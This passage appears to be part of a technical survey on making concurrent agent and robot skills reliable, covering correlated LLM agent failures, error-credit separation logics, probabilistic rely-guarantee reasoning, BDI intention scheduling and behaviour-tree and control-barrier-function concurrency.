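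*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the independence assumption on language-model agents. In 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program scored both. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but it made no further difference whether that model came from another vendor.

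Suppose two such agents each fail on 5% of missions. With 90% overlap in their failures, both fail on about 4.7% of missions, while independence predicts 0.25%. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, it is far less useful than independence would suggest. If the job needs both agents to succeed, the overlap helps, because more of their failures fall on the same missions. Both then succeed on about 94.7% of missions instead of 90.25%.

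A shared budget can make one skill succeed only when the other fails, whereas a shared model tends to make skills fail together. Suppose the two repaired purchasing skills, which check and spend in one step, each go first half the time. Each gets its item in half the runs. Multiplying these rates gives a one-in-four chance that both succeed, but they never do. A designer who multiplies success rates has to know which effect dominates.

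Measuring joint runs can give a tighter bound than adding failure rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about dependence, the guaranteed joint success of m components is zero once their average reliability falls to 1 − 1/m, which is 0.75 for four components. They therefore also measure how often groups of components succeed together, and calculate the lowest joint reliability consistent with those measurements and their sampling error. On data from a four-stage pipeline, increasing the number of measured quantities from ten to fourteen raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41. They advise against fitting a standard model of dependence instead, because if the model is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

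### Schedulers that see random outcomes

The altered environment in the proof consists of other skills, which react to what skill *i* has done. If *i* makes a random choice that shows up in a file or a queue, the others may act on it. So e_i must hold even when the behavior of the environment or the scheduler depends on earlier random outcomes.

Suppose a skill sends a job to one of two servers at random, and its rely condition allows other skills to restart one server while the job runs. A restart loses any job on that server. If another skill decides in advance which server to restart, the job fails half the time. If it restarts whichever server is busier, the job may fail every time. Both behaviors satisfy the rely condition, so e_i must cover the worse one and is 1.

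An environment is *adaptive* if it sees random outcomes before making its choices and *oblivious* if it fixes its choices beforehand. Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic*, illustrate the difference with a computer that can keep one of two memory pages in its cache. When the environment requests the missing page, the computer fetches it and chooses at random which page to keep. An adaptive environment can make all n requests miss by always requesting the missing page. An oblivious one causes n misses in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten requests.

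A schedule that never looks at the state can still depend on random outcomes. In another of their examples, a program flips a coin x. If x is 0, it asks the scheduler for a value y. In either case it then asks for a value z. If the scheduler's fixed list of answers is 1, 0, then z is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1.

- If x = 1, the program skips y, and z takes the first answer, which is 1.
- If x = 0, y takes the first answer, and z takes the second, which is 0.

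So z always equals x, even though the scheduler wrote its list before the flip, because the coin changed how many answers the program used before reaching z. Language-model agents create many opportunities for this because their number of tool calls varies at random from run to run, and each extra call shifts the timing of everything after it.

Chen and colleagues' logic tracks which random outcomes are still private and which may have leaked in this way, and lets a proof treat only the private ones as independent of the scheduler. Its programs have no parallel composition, so a proof can represent another skill only as a series of choices by the adversary. A designer who knows that the scheduler is oblivious may use the smaller e_i that this permits, but the scheduler is not oblivious when agents read one another's files.

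### Error credits

The first-violation bound treats the probability of failure like money, adding up what each skill may use. Error credits make this exact. They come from Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024), in *Error Credits*, who built a separation logic called Eris for programs that make random choices. Let credit(ε) be the right to fail with probability ε. The triple

{P * credit(ε)} C {Q}

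means that if P holds at the start, the probability that C crashes or ends without Q is at most ε. Three rules govern the credits:

- Credits split and join by addition: credit(ε₁ + ε₂) ⇔ credit(ε₁) * credit(ε₂).
- When a program makes a random draw, the proof may give different outcomes different amounts of credit, as long as the average over the outcomes is no more than it had before.
- In any case where the proof holds credit(1), it may dismiss the case, because a failure probability of at most 1 is true of anything.

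The first rule is the one for budget tokens, under which amounts add. Two skills that each need credit(0.07) together need credit(0.14), the same sum as in the first-violation bound. Twenty such skills need credit(1.4), which is more than any useful proof can start with.

The second rule can give a tighter bound than adding up worst cases. Suppose a skill processes a random number of files, evenly distributed from 0 to 10, and each file may cause a failure with probability 0.01. Covering the worst case of ten files would take credit(0.10), but credit(0.05) is enough because the skill processes five files on average.

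*Modular Reasoning about Error Bounds for Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) extends Eris to concurrent programs in a logic called Coneris. In its introductory example, two threads each draw a number from 0 to 3 uniformly at random and atomically add it to a counter that starts at 0. The counter should end above 0, and it fails to only if both threads draw 0, which has probability 1/16.

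The obvious proof, which splits the credit evenly between the threads, works only if they start with ¼ in total, four times the true probability of failure. If they start with only that probability, each thread gets 1/32. A thread can put all of its credit on the outcome 0, which has probability ¼, and so hold 4 × 1/32 = 1/8 if it draws 0. If both draw 0, they hold ¼ between them, which is too little to dismiss the case.

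Li and colleagues instead put the credit in a shared invariant, where either thread can use it during a single atomic step.

1. The invariant starts with credit(1/16).
2. Whichever thread draws first takes the credit. It assigns ¼ to the outcome 0 and nothing to the others, which averages ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. It then puts what it has back.
3. If the first draw was above 0, the counter will end above 0 whatever the second thread does.
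4. If the first draw was 0, the second thread finds credit(¼). It assigns 1 to the outcome 0 and nothing to the others, which averages ¼.
5. If the second draw is also 0, the proof holds credit(1) and dismisses the case.

The argument does not depend on which thread draws first. Li and colleagues prove that a bound obtained in Coneris holds for every scheduler, including one that bases its choices on the state of all the threads and the whole memory and also chooses at random. They know of no earlier logic of this kind that could prove the 1/16 bound for this program. They have also verified larger programs in Coneris, such as a concurrent Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that sometimes wrongly reports that an item is present. A computer has checked all their proofs.

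In Coneris, the credits bound only the probability of a wrong result or a crash. Aguirre and colleagues have a version of Eris whose credits also bound the probability of running forever, but only for sequential programs.

The programs in these logics draw from known distributions. An agent's code doesn't specify how likely a model call is to go wrong, so a proof about agents would have to assume a measured probability. Error credits could then account correctly for how the failures combine, but they can't correct a probability measured in the wrong environment.

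### Probabilistic versions of rely-guarantee reasoning

Other work puts probabilities into the rely and guarantee conditions themselves. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) lets a component's contract describe some inputs as random and others as arbitrary, and shows how to analyse a system's reliability part by part. *Probabilistic Rely-guarantee Calculus* (McIver, Rabehaja and Struth, 2014) extends Jones's rules to programs with random choices and shared variables.

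One of their rules is the special case of the first-violation bound in which every g_i is 0. If two components always keep guarantee conditions that satisfy each other's rely conditions, and they reach their goals with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂ when their rely conditions hold, then both reach their goals with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

McIver and colleagues tested the rule on a faulty version of the sieve of Eratosthenes. Two threads share the set of numbers from 2 to 15. One tries to remove the six multiples of 2 above 2, and the other tries to remove the four multiples of 3 above 3. Each attempt works with probability p, and each thread guarantees that it never adds a number. The first thread removes all its multiples with probability at least p⁶, and the second with probability at least p⁴, so the rule gives a lower bound of p⁶ + p⁴ − 1 on the probability that every non-prime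 is removed.

| Probability that each removal works | Bound from the rule | Refined bound, p⁸ | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Below about 0.868, the rule gives no useful bound. It is loose because it ignores that both threads try to remove 6 and 12, so one can succeed where the other fails. The refined bound also uses the fact that removals commute and that no thread puts a number back.

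A probabilistic guarantee condition is harder to write than an ordinary one because it must still be transitive. "Each step corrupts the file with probability at most 0.01" is not transitive, because two steps may corrupt it with probability 0.0199. McIver and colleagues acknowledge that useful transitive conditions are difficult to construct. Each g_i covers violations over the skill's whole run, which avoids this difficulty, though a skill that runs longer may need a larger g_i.

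McIver and colleagues also assume that drawing a random value and writing the result happen in one atomic step. Their rules cover only programs that finish and have finitely many possible states.

Other logics describe more than a bound. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2026) introduces one that can specify the full distribution of a concurrent program's outcomes, though Li and colleagues note that it excludes programs that allocate memory as they run. None of these methods covers how a designer should obtain the probabilities for a learned skill.

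### Measuring a rate under interference

A success rate is an average over the states a skill happened to meet during its tests, and another skill can change how often each state occurs. Imagine a delivery robot that succeeds with probability 0.98 when a certain door is open and 0.20 when it is closed. In tests where the robot runs alone, the door is open 95% of the time, so the measured rate is

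0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.94

Now a cleaning skill runs in the same building and leaves the door closed half the time. The delivery skill hasn't changed, but its success rate falls to 0.59. If the cleaning skill always closes the door just before the robot arrives, the rate is 0.20, so e is 0.80 under a rely condition that lets others move the door freely. If the rely condition instead forbids closing the door during a delivery, e may be close to the robot's failure rate with the door open, but the cleaning skill then has to meet that condition.

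A first step is to specify which states a rate covers. *Raven* (2026), a paper from EverMind AI about a system that coordinates agents, gives each operation an error bound for a stated family of starting states, provided the earlier steps succeeded. This suits agents that hand work to one another. For concurrent skills, one must also specify what others may change after a skill has started.

To estimate e_i, a tester therefore has to sample three things:

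- starting states that satisfy the precondition, including those that the skill rarely meets alone;
- changes by others that the rely condition allows, inserted between the skill's atomic steps;
- environments that choose these changes in response to what the skill has done.

For a language-model agent, the test software could pause the agent between tool calls, make a change that the rely condition allows, such as editing a file or lowering a balance, and then let the agent continue.

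Inserting changes at random isn't enough, because e_i must cover the worst permitted environment and random tests measure an average one. Suppose a skill has ten gaps between steps, the rely condition permits five kinds of change, and one particular change in one particular gap always makes the skill fail. The worst permitted environment makes that change in that gap every time, so e_i is 1. A random test that makes one change per run does so in only one run out of 50 on average. Passing 59 random runs without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below 0.05, and this skill has about a 30% chance of passing all 59.

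Running each of the 50 combinations 59 times takes 2,950 runs and would expose the problem. It would still miss failures that need two changes, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each further change. The tester can instead search for harmful changes, as some robot policies are trained against a second policy that disturbs them. Finding a bad environment can prove that e_i is at least some value, but failing to find one doesn't prove that e_i is small.

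The tester can estimate g_i in the same runs by checking the state before and after each of the skill's changes against its guarantee condition. These tests need interference too, because a skill that meets its guarantee condition when run alone may break it when the shared state changes unexpectedly. For example, an agent that finds an unexpected edit in a shared file may try to repair the file by restoring the old version.

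Large groups of skills need very low failure and violation rates, which take many runs to establish. For twenty skills to succeed together nine times in ten, each needs e_i + g_i of at most 0.005. Showing this for all twenty at once with 95% confidence, even in a single fixed environment, takes about 1,200 runs of each skill with no failures or violations.

Testing the skills together is better for a fixed pair that will always run together, because the tester doesn't have to invent an environment. But a library of 50 skills has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and updating one skill invalidates every measurement that included it. Rates measured under a rely condition can be reused with any partner whose guarantee condition implies it, so a demanding test of each skill may take less work in the long run.

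## Ordering the steps of several plans inside one agent

An agent with several goals can interfere with itself, because a step towards one goal may undo something another goal needs. But an agent that runs all the skills itself has an advantage over separate programs, because it can choose the order of the steps. Rely-guarantee reasoning and separation logic have to allow for any order that might occur.

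### Belief-desire-intention agents and goal-plan trees

Most research on this problem concerns *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. A BDI agent has beliefs about its environment, goals, and a library of plans, usually written by a developer. A plan's steps are either actions, which change the environment directly, or subgoals, which need plans of their own. When the agent adopts a goal, it picks a plan and begins to carry it out, which creates an *intention*. An agent can have many intentions at once, and in each cycle it runs a step of one or more of them.

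Popular software for building these agents leaves developers to handle interference. Winikoff (2011), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, noted that platforms such as Jason, JACK and 2APL did not try to detect interactions between goals. By default, Jason uses *round robin* scheduling, which gives each intention a turn.

To detect a clash, an agent needs a description of what its intentions may do later. A *goal-plan tree* has a goal at the root, the plans that could achieve it on the next level, the steps of each plan below that, and so on down. A goal needs only one of its plans, but a plan needs all of its steps. For example, a lift controller might have the goal of taking a passenger from floor 2 to floor 5, with one plan:

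1. Subgoal: the lift is at floor 2.
2. Action: the passenger boards.
3. Subgoal: the lift is at floor 5.
4. Action: the passenger gets out.

Each subgoal has two plans, one that moves the lift and one that does nothing because the lift is already there.

Boarding requires the lift to be at floor 2, and the first subgoal makes that true. An effect that one step creates and a later step needs is a *prepared condition* (the BDI literature calls it a preparatory effect, or p-effect). It must last until the later step has happened. Its *size* is the number of points between the two steps at which a step of another intention could run, which is 1 here. A larger size means more chances for another intention to destroy the condition.

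A prepared condition resembles an assertion that must be stable, but a BDI agent can protect it without a rely condition by delaying its other intentions.

### Delaying goals that would clash

When an agent adopts a goal, it has not yet chosen most of the plans it will use, so it does not know exactly what pursuing the goal will change. In *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003) dealt with this by summarising each goal-plan tree as a list of the conditions and effects that will definitely occur and those that may occur. Suppose a cleaning robot can dry a floor by opening a window or by switching on a fan, and both plans put out a warning sign. "The sign is out" is a definite effect of the goal, and "the window is open" is a possible one.

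The summaries can be computed from the bottom of the tree up before the agent runs, and the agent updates them as it makes its choices. It then compares each new goal or subgoal with the conditions it is protecting, which are the prepared conditions still in use and the *in-conditions*, which must hold throughout a plan. If the new goal will clash or may clash with one of these conditions, the agent delays the goal until that condition no longer needs protection. For example, if the lift has arrived at floor 2 and another passenger calls it to floor 7, the agent delays the move until the first passenger has boarded.

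Summaries let an agent settle the order early. *Plan Summary Information*, part of a 2007 paper by Clement, Durfee and Barrett, explains that a solution found from summaries will succeed however the agent later fills in the details, because the summaries include every condition that could matter. However, the agent may sometimes wait unnecessarily. For example, it may delay drying the floor because it might open a window, and then use the fan instead.

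Winikoff's framework adds resources, with a lower and an upper bound on what each plan requires. Plans can reuse some resources, such as a communication channel, and use up others, such as fuel or money. If the agent's goals together need more than it has, it suspends a goal whose removal would ease the shortage, and resumes it when there is enough. An agent with both purchasing goals and a budget of 100 would suspend one goal before spending anything.

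### The Mars rover

Delaying a plan helps only if some order of the plans is safe. *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) describes a Mars rover for which neither order is safe. The rover has to perform a rock experiment and upload an image, and it has a two-step plan for each.

| Step | Needs | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a rock sample | the rover is in position at the rock | none |
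| Analyse the sample | nothing further | overwrites the data buffer |
| Compress the image | the image is in the data buffer | none |
| Transmit the image | nothing further | turns the rover out of position |

At the start the rover is in position and the image is in the buffer, so either plan would succeed alone. If the rover does the whole rock experiment first, the analysis overwrites the image and there is nothing left to compress. If it does the whole upload first, it turns and is no longer in position to collect the sample. To achieve both goals, it has to collect the sample and compress the image before doing either of the other two steps.

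Four of the six interleavings satisfy this, and they follow the same pattern as the four that overdraw the shared budget. The two runs that finish one skill before starting the other are safe for the budget, but they are the only ones that fail for the rover.

So running skills one at a time is not always safe. It prevents other skills from changing anything while a skill runs, but it doesn't keep the skill's precondition true until its turn comes. A lock that reserved the buffer and the rover's position for one whole plan at a time would make the rover fail at one of its goals. So would a rule that accepts only serializable runs, since running the plans one after another never achieves both goals. Some interleaving of the plans' steps does achieve both, unlike in the budget example, where no order could have paid for both items.

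Treating whole plans as units is an old limitation. Tate (1975) observed that the early planning programs STRIPS and HACKER could reverse the order of goals only within one level of their hierarchy, so they could solve only some problems with interacting goals. Summary information has a similar limit, because the agent can switch to another intention only when a plan reaches a subgoal, and the rover's plans have no subgoals. Taken literally, the rule would delay each plan to protect the other, and neither would start.

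An extra plan could also let the rover recover, for example by turning it back towards the rock after the upload. Sometimes another intention already contains a step with the same effect. *Robust Execution of BDI Agent Programs by Exploiting Synergies Between Intentions*, by Yao, Logan and Thangarajah, uses such steps to recover from failures. If a plan is stuck because its next step's precondition is false, the agent looks for a step in another intention that would make that precondition true again.

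### Searching for a good interleaving

At each point, the agent chooses which intention to advance and, if the next step is a subgoal, which plan to use for it. Researchers now call this problem *intention progression*, and Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2017) called for a contest on it in *Progressing Intention Progression*. An agent can't check every possibility, because ten plans with 15 actions each have about 4 × 10¹⁴¹ interleavings, even before counting the choices between plans. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, showed that a version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

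Yao and Logan therefore sample interleavings, using a form of Monte Carlo tree search that other researchers had developed for single-player puzzles. Each node of the search tree represents a partial interleaving and the state it leads to. Before each step, the agent repeats the following round 100 times:

1. Starting from the present state, follow the most promising branches to a node at the edge of the search tree. The measure of promise also favours branches that the search has rarely tried.
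2. Add a new node for every step that some intention could take next.
3. Pick one of the new nodes at random and run ten simulations from it. Each simulation keeps choosing random executable steps until all goals are achieved or no step can run. The best simulation determines the node's score.
4. Use this score to update every node on the path back to the present state.

The agent then takes the first step of the branch that achieves the most goals. If two branches tie, it prefers the fairer one, meaning the one with less variation in how long each goal takes from adoption to completion.

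In the rover example, suppose the search tries collecting the sample first. A random simulation then has an even chance of analysing the sample next, which achieves one goal, or compressing the image, which achieves both. The chance that ten simulations all miss the better result is 1 in 1,024. Once the rover has collected the sample, simulations always achieve two goals if they start by compressing the image and one if they start by analysing the sample, so the rover compresses the image.

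Scoring by the best simulation instead of the average makes sense because the agent controls every step. If one simulated run succeeds, the agent can repeat it, as long as nothing else changes the environment.

### How the methods compare

Yao and Logan tested four methods on randomly generated goal-plan trees. Each test had 50 sets of ten trees, and the trees in a set used the same 20 true-or-false variables for their conditions and effects. The trees were five levels deep, with at most two plans for each goal. Each tree could achieve its goal when run alone, so in an unchanging environment any unachieved goal was due to interference.

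To make conflicts harder to avoid, Yao and Logan increased the share of goals that had only one plan. The table shows the average number of goals achieved, out of ten, when each plan had three actions and all subgoals depended on prepared conditions.

| Goals with only one plan | Round robin | First in, first out | Summary information | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.82 | 10 | 9.72 | 10 |
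| 25% | 2.76 | 8.92 | 9.24 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 7.92 | 8.88 | 10 |
| 75% | 2.12 | 7.36 | 8.52 | 10 |

Round robin did worst because it gives other intentions the most opportunities to break a condition that one intention has set up. Agre and Horswill's guarantee for fair interleavings doesn't apply here, because it requires separate objects and these trees shared all their variables. Round robin does solve the rover example, since taking turns puts both first steps before both second steps. In a separate test with ten lift requests in a ten-floor building, it delivered only 1.1 passengers on average, because it would send the lift to one passenger's floor and then to the next before the first passenger could board.

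*First in, first out* finishes each intention before starting the next, so no other intention can undo a condition that an earlier step has set up. It still lost 2.64 goals out of ten in the hardest case because, as in the rover example, finished plans left the variables in states that made later plans impossible. When every goal had two plans, this method lost no goals, because one of the two could always start.

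The search was also the fairest method. In the top row of the table, the variance in completion time was 19 for the search, 373 for summary information and 1,856 for first in, first out. Lengthening the plans to five actions widened the gap in goals achieved. When 75% of goals had only one plan, the search then achieved 10 goals, compared with 8.3 for summary information, 6.52 for first in, first out and 1.32 for round robin.

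The results show that every set had good interleavings and that random sampling could find them. But the search had an advantage, because its simulations followed exactly the same rules as the test environment. An agent with a less accurate model of its actions would do worse, and these tests don't measure how much worse.

### When the environment changes

Yao and Logan then made each variable flip at random times, regardless of what the agent did. To handle these changes, the search also uses *coverage*, the percentage of possible states in which an intention has a usable plan for its subgoals. An intention with low coverage is more likely to get stuck if something changes. When changes are frequent and two steps are expected to achieve the same number of goals, the search advances the intention with lower coverage first.

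They compared it with two existing methods that always choose the intention with the lowest coverage among those that can advance. One keeps its choice until that intention finishes or gets stuck, while the other reconsiders at every subgoal. In the easiest of these tests, each goal had two plans of three actions, and the methods achieved the following numbers of goals out of ten.

| Changes per cycle | Round robin | First in, first out | Coverage, staying | Coverage, reconsidering | Search |
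|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 8.92 | 9.52 | 8.88 | 9.82 |
| 0.97 | 1.06 | 5.40 | 8.62 | 8.64 | 9.40 |
| 1.91 | 1.00 | 3.28 | 8.16 | 8.56 | 9.08 |

All the methods, including the search, achieved fewer goals as the environment changed faster. The search builds a new search tree after each change instead of predicting changes. With five actions per plan and the fastest changes, it achieved 8.72 goals, against 8.18 for the better coverage method and 1.84 for first in, first out.

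The random flips represent everything outside the agent's control, including other agents. But the flips do not depend on what the agent does, so a second agent that reacts to the first could do more damage than these figures show.

### Goals with conditions to maintain

The goals so far are all things the agent must bring about, but an agent may also have to keep something true, such as having charge in its battery. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) added such goals to the search. With a *reactive* maintenance goal, the agent can run a recovery plan, such as recharging, only after the goal's condition has failed, so the condition needs a safety margin. With a *proactive* one, the agent can run the recovery plan at any time, which works when it can predict the failure.

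They tested both kinds on a simulated rover that had to visit up to 15 places on a grid and return to a depot to recharge. Every method reached all the places, so they compared battery use. The rover used less battery with the search than with earlier methods for reactive and proactive goals, partly because the search could combine journeys that served several goals. It also used less battery with proactive goals than with reactive ones.

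In that work, maintenance goals are separate from the goals they constrain. Yao, Alechina and Logan (2024), in *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, let one goal combine the two, as in "travel to location A while not exceeding a gradient of 5%". They write goals with three operators:

- F φ: φ becomes true at some point.
- ψ U φ: φ becomes true at some point, and ψ holds at every moment until then.
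- G ψ: ψ holds at every moment from now on.

Goal-plan trees don't suit these goals. A tree may need exponentially many branches to show every order in which a goal's tasks can be done, and it can't represent a condition on the whole run. Yao, Alechina and Logan replace the tree with a *reward machine*, a small diagram of the phases of a task. For a rover that must reach a cell without falling into a hole, the machine has a starting phase, a phase that rewards reaching the cell, and a phase that penalizes falling into a hole. Software can generate the machine from the formula. The search then works as before, except that it scores each simulation by its total rewards and penalties.

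This lets a developer reuse a simple plan under new conditions. In their test, the rover had to perform between 8 and 15 experiments on a 21 × 21 grid with ten holes, and could recharge once. None of its movement plans took the holes into account, so the search had to avoid them by choosing which plans to use and in what order. Over 50 runs for each number of experiments, the rover completed every experiment when there were 11 or fewer, and an average of 14.5 when there were 15. A fall or an empty battery would have scored minus infinity, so the finite averages show that neither happened in any run. Some of the missed experiments may have been impossible, because some random layouts had no complete solution. Yao, Alechina and Logan didn't run other methods on the same task.

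Plans can also be learned policies. A plan only has to return its next step on request, so the search can mix a policy trained by reinforcement learning with plans written by hand. Learning which goals to commit to is less advanced, and the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) found that researchers had paid little attention to it.

### Suspending a plan when others interfere

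A search can order only the steps its own agent controls. *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2023) extends intention scheduling to agents that have to infer one another's goals from behaviour. Another approach is to watch for interference and pause.

*Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) describes a method that lets a developer attach a condition to a plan. A monitor checks the condition against changes in the agent's beliefs and goals, including those caused by its other plans or by other agents. If a change violates the condition, the agent suspends the plan instead of abandoning it. The monitor works out what would undo the violation and resumes the plan once that has happened.

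For example, an assistant is booking a dentist's appointment for 15:00, as long as nobody blocks that time while the plan is running. The user blocks it to go to the cinema, so the assistant suspends the plan. When the cinema trip is cancelled, the user unblocks the time and the plan resumes.

Suspending a plan protects only its remaining steps. In the example, the assistant has already sent its request to the dentist when the user blocks the time, and the suspension doesn't withdraw it. If the user had gone to the cinema, the appointment would still have been in the dentist's diary. Ferrando and Cardoso chose to monitor beliefs and goals instead of actions because the effects of actions are often irreversible. They also don't guarantee that a suitable recovery condition exists, so a plan may stay suspended forever. They demonstrated the method on this scenario and didn't measure how often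 it saves a plan.

### What the agent must know about its actions

Both the summaries and the search depend on declared conditions and effects. For the search, a developer must declare what every action needs and changes, and the agent derives the conditions of whole plans from these declarations. Yao and Logan acknowledge the extra work but note that some agent languages already require it. Yao, Alechina and Logan also assume that an action whose preconditions hold always has its declared effects, but say the method could be extended to uncertain actions.

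When a declaration is missing, the search can accept an order that fails. The rover's declarations don't specify where the compressed image is stored. If it stays in the data buffer, analysing the sample before transmitting the image destroys the image, so two of the four interleavings that the search counts as successes would fail. Likewise, the search could not protect a transcription skill from the audiobook skill that deletes its source recordings unless someone had declared the deletion.

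The method also needs actions that are fast to simulate. With 150 actions still to come, 1,000 simulations take up to 150,000 simulated steps. Yao and Logan's program did this in 35 milliseconds because each step only looked up and changed a few variables. If a language model chooses a skill's steps, every simulated step would need a model call. At one second per call, a single decision could take more than 40 hours.

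## Robot skills that share a body

A robot that follows a person can run two skills at once, one that drives the base and one that keeps the person in view. *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) describes how these skills can conflict. When the robot loses track of its position, the navigation skill turns the head to look for landmarks while the gaze skill turns it towards the person. Two agents can avoid a conflict over a file by working on separate copies, but these skills have to share the head. Skills that use different motors still affect each other through the body's weight and momentum.

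### Behaviour trees and their parallel node

Colledanchise and Natale work with behaviour trees. Game developers invented these to control computer characters, and many robots now use them. The leaves of a tree are actions and checks. The root sends activation signals, called ticks, many times a second. A node runs only while it receives ticks, and it reports success, failure or "still running" to its parent. A sequence node moves on to its next child when the previous one succeeds, and a fallback node moves on when the previous one fails. A parallel node ticks all its children at once. A decorator has one child and decides whether ticks reach it.

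Designers of behavior trees seldom used the parallel node. Colledanchise and Natale (2018), in *Improving the Parallel Execution of Behavior Trees*, explain that the node's usual definition assumes that its children work on separate parts of the state. Some designers gave the children fixed priorities, but then a low-priority child may never run. Others wrote the tree so that clashing actions never overlapped, which requires knowing what every action uses internally.

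The 2018 paper gives two examples of interference between skills. A robot that searches the floor for objects may drive too fast for its recognition skill to spot them, so its driving and recognition skills have to keep pace with each other. A robot with two warning messages may try to play both through one loudspeaker at once, so the skills that play them have to take turns.

Colledanchise and Natale handle both cases by having each node report its progress, from 0 to 1, and the resources it currently needs. A *progress decorator* holds back any child that gets too far ahead. It can use fixed checkpoints, which no child passes until all have reached them, or a threshold Δ, the largest lead any child may have over the slowest. For example, a robot pulls a door open with its arm while its base backs away. The arm's progress rises by 0.015 per step and the base's by 0.01, so without the decorator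 the arm would finish when the base was only two thirds of the way. With checkpoints at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the arm waits at each one until the base catches up.

A *resource decorator* ticks its child only if everything the child needs is free or already assigned to it. The child gets all its resources at once, so it never holds one while waiting for another, the pattern that caused the deadlocks in earlier sections. Each refusal raises the child's priority by an amount g that the designer chooses. Colledanchise and Natale tested this with three simulated robots that shared three charging cables and needed two each. With g = 0, the first robot to get its cables kept them until its battery was full, whereas with g = 1 the robots took turns.

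### What the experiments and proofs cover

In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting, using more checkpoints or a smaller Δ kept two actions closer together but made motion stop-start and runs longer.

Colledanchise and Natale also tried the decorators on three real robots. An iCub humanoid had to look and point in the same direction. Without synchronisation, its head moved much faster than its arm, and the average gap in progress between them was 0.4176. With Δ = 0.1, the gap fell to 0.0964, but the movement took about twice as long because the iCub makes small movements slowly. A Panda arm had to push a piston into a cylinder while keeping it aligned. Without synchronisation, the piston hit the cylinder and a safety fault stopped the robot. With synchronisation, the arm paused, realigned the piston and carried on.

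The third robot, an R1, took an object from a person's hand and drove away with it. Its original tree did this one step at a time. In the new tree, driving and closing its hand both reserve the base, so the R1 stands still while it grasps but can position its arm while driving. None of the three experiments measured a failure rate.

The formal results show that skills synchronised by the decorators still finish if each skill finishes successfully in finite time on its own, keeps receiving ticks until then and reports progress 1 when it succeeds. The 2018 paper also assumes that an action stops almost at once when its ticks stop, and that neither skill's progress depends on the other's. Without the second assumption, the skills can deadlock. Suppose the base can't start moving until the arm has opened the door a fifth of the way, and Δ is 0.1. The arm stops at a progress of about 0.1 to wait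 for the base, the base waits for the door, and neither moves again.

Colledanchise and Natale also give a proof that no skill starves if the priority increment g is always positive. The proof shows only that the waiting skill's priority keeps rising, which isn't quite enough. Increments of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive but never add up to more than 1, so a rival with a priority of 5 would keep the resource. A constant increment avoids this problem.

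A third result is that a safe skill remains safe when paused. The proof assumes that a paused skill leaves the state unchanged. That is reasonable for an arm with brakes, but not for a humanoid, which falls over if paused mid-stride.

### Two safety filters, one motor

Skills that need the same motor at every moment can't take turns using it. A common design sends each proposed command through a *safety filter*, which changes the command as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. Even if two filters each work on their own, there may be no command that satisfies both conditions.

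For example, a robot in a narrow corridor can drive at any velocity u from −1 to 1 m/s, where positive means forwards. One trolley is 0.3 m behind it and moving towards it at 0.8 m/s, and another is 0.4 m ahead and moving towards it at 0.6 m/s. The robot has a filter for each trolley, and each filter limits the rate at which its gap shrinks, in metres per second, to the gap's current length in metres.

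- Rear filter: u − 0.8 ≥ −0.3, so u must be at least 0.5.
- Front filter: −u − 0.6 ≥ −0.4, so u must be at most −0.2.

Either filter alone can always be satisfied, since even with no gap left the first needs only 0.8 and the second −0.6, but together they rule out every speed. Applying them in turn satisfies only the last one, and averaging 0.5 and −0.2 gives 0.15, which breaks both conditions. Better scheduling can't remove the conflict, because both conditions apply at the same instant. With these speeds, they conflict whenever the two gaps add up to less than 1.4 m, so the robot has to leave the corridor before then.

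Each gap in this example is a *control barrier function*. Such a function h is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, h qualifies if there is a constant α > 0 such that in every state some command u gives

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The maximum rate at which h is allowed to fall shrinks as the system approaches the edge and reaches zero there. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe if its controller is sufficiently smooth and always obeys the condition. The corridor filters use α = 1.

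Several barrier functions are *compatible* if, in every safe state, one command within the motors' limits satisfies all their conditions at once. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) gives a test for a single state when the command u has no limits. If each condition is written as cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, the conditions are compatible exactly when every set of non-negative weights that makes the weighted sum of the dᵢ zero also makes the weighted sum of the cᵢ at least zero. In the corridor, the conditions are −0.5 + u ≥ 0 and −0.2 − u ≥ 0. With both weights equal to 1, the u terms cancel and the constants add up to −0.7, so no command satisfies both conditions.

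Cohen and colleagues also prove that the conditions are compatible for a useful class of systems. Suppose a controller has to keep each of several quantities, such as a drone's height and sideways position, between a fixed lower and upper bound, and the commands can steer each quantity independently. The two conditions on each quantity then always leave an interval of allowed commands, because the interval's width is proportional to the distance between the bounds. Conditions on different quantities don't conflict because the commands steer them separately. But they say that their results don't account for limits on the command, so the interval could run from 5 to 6 when the motor can deliver at most 1.

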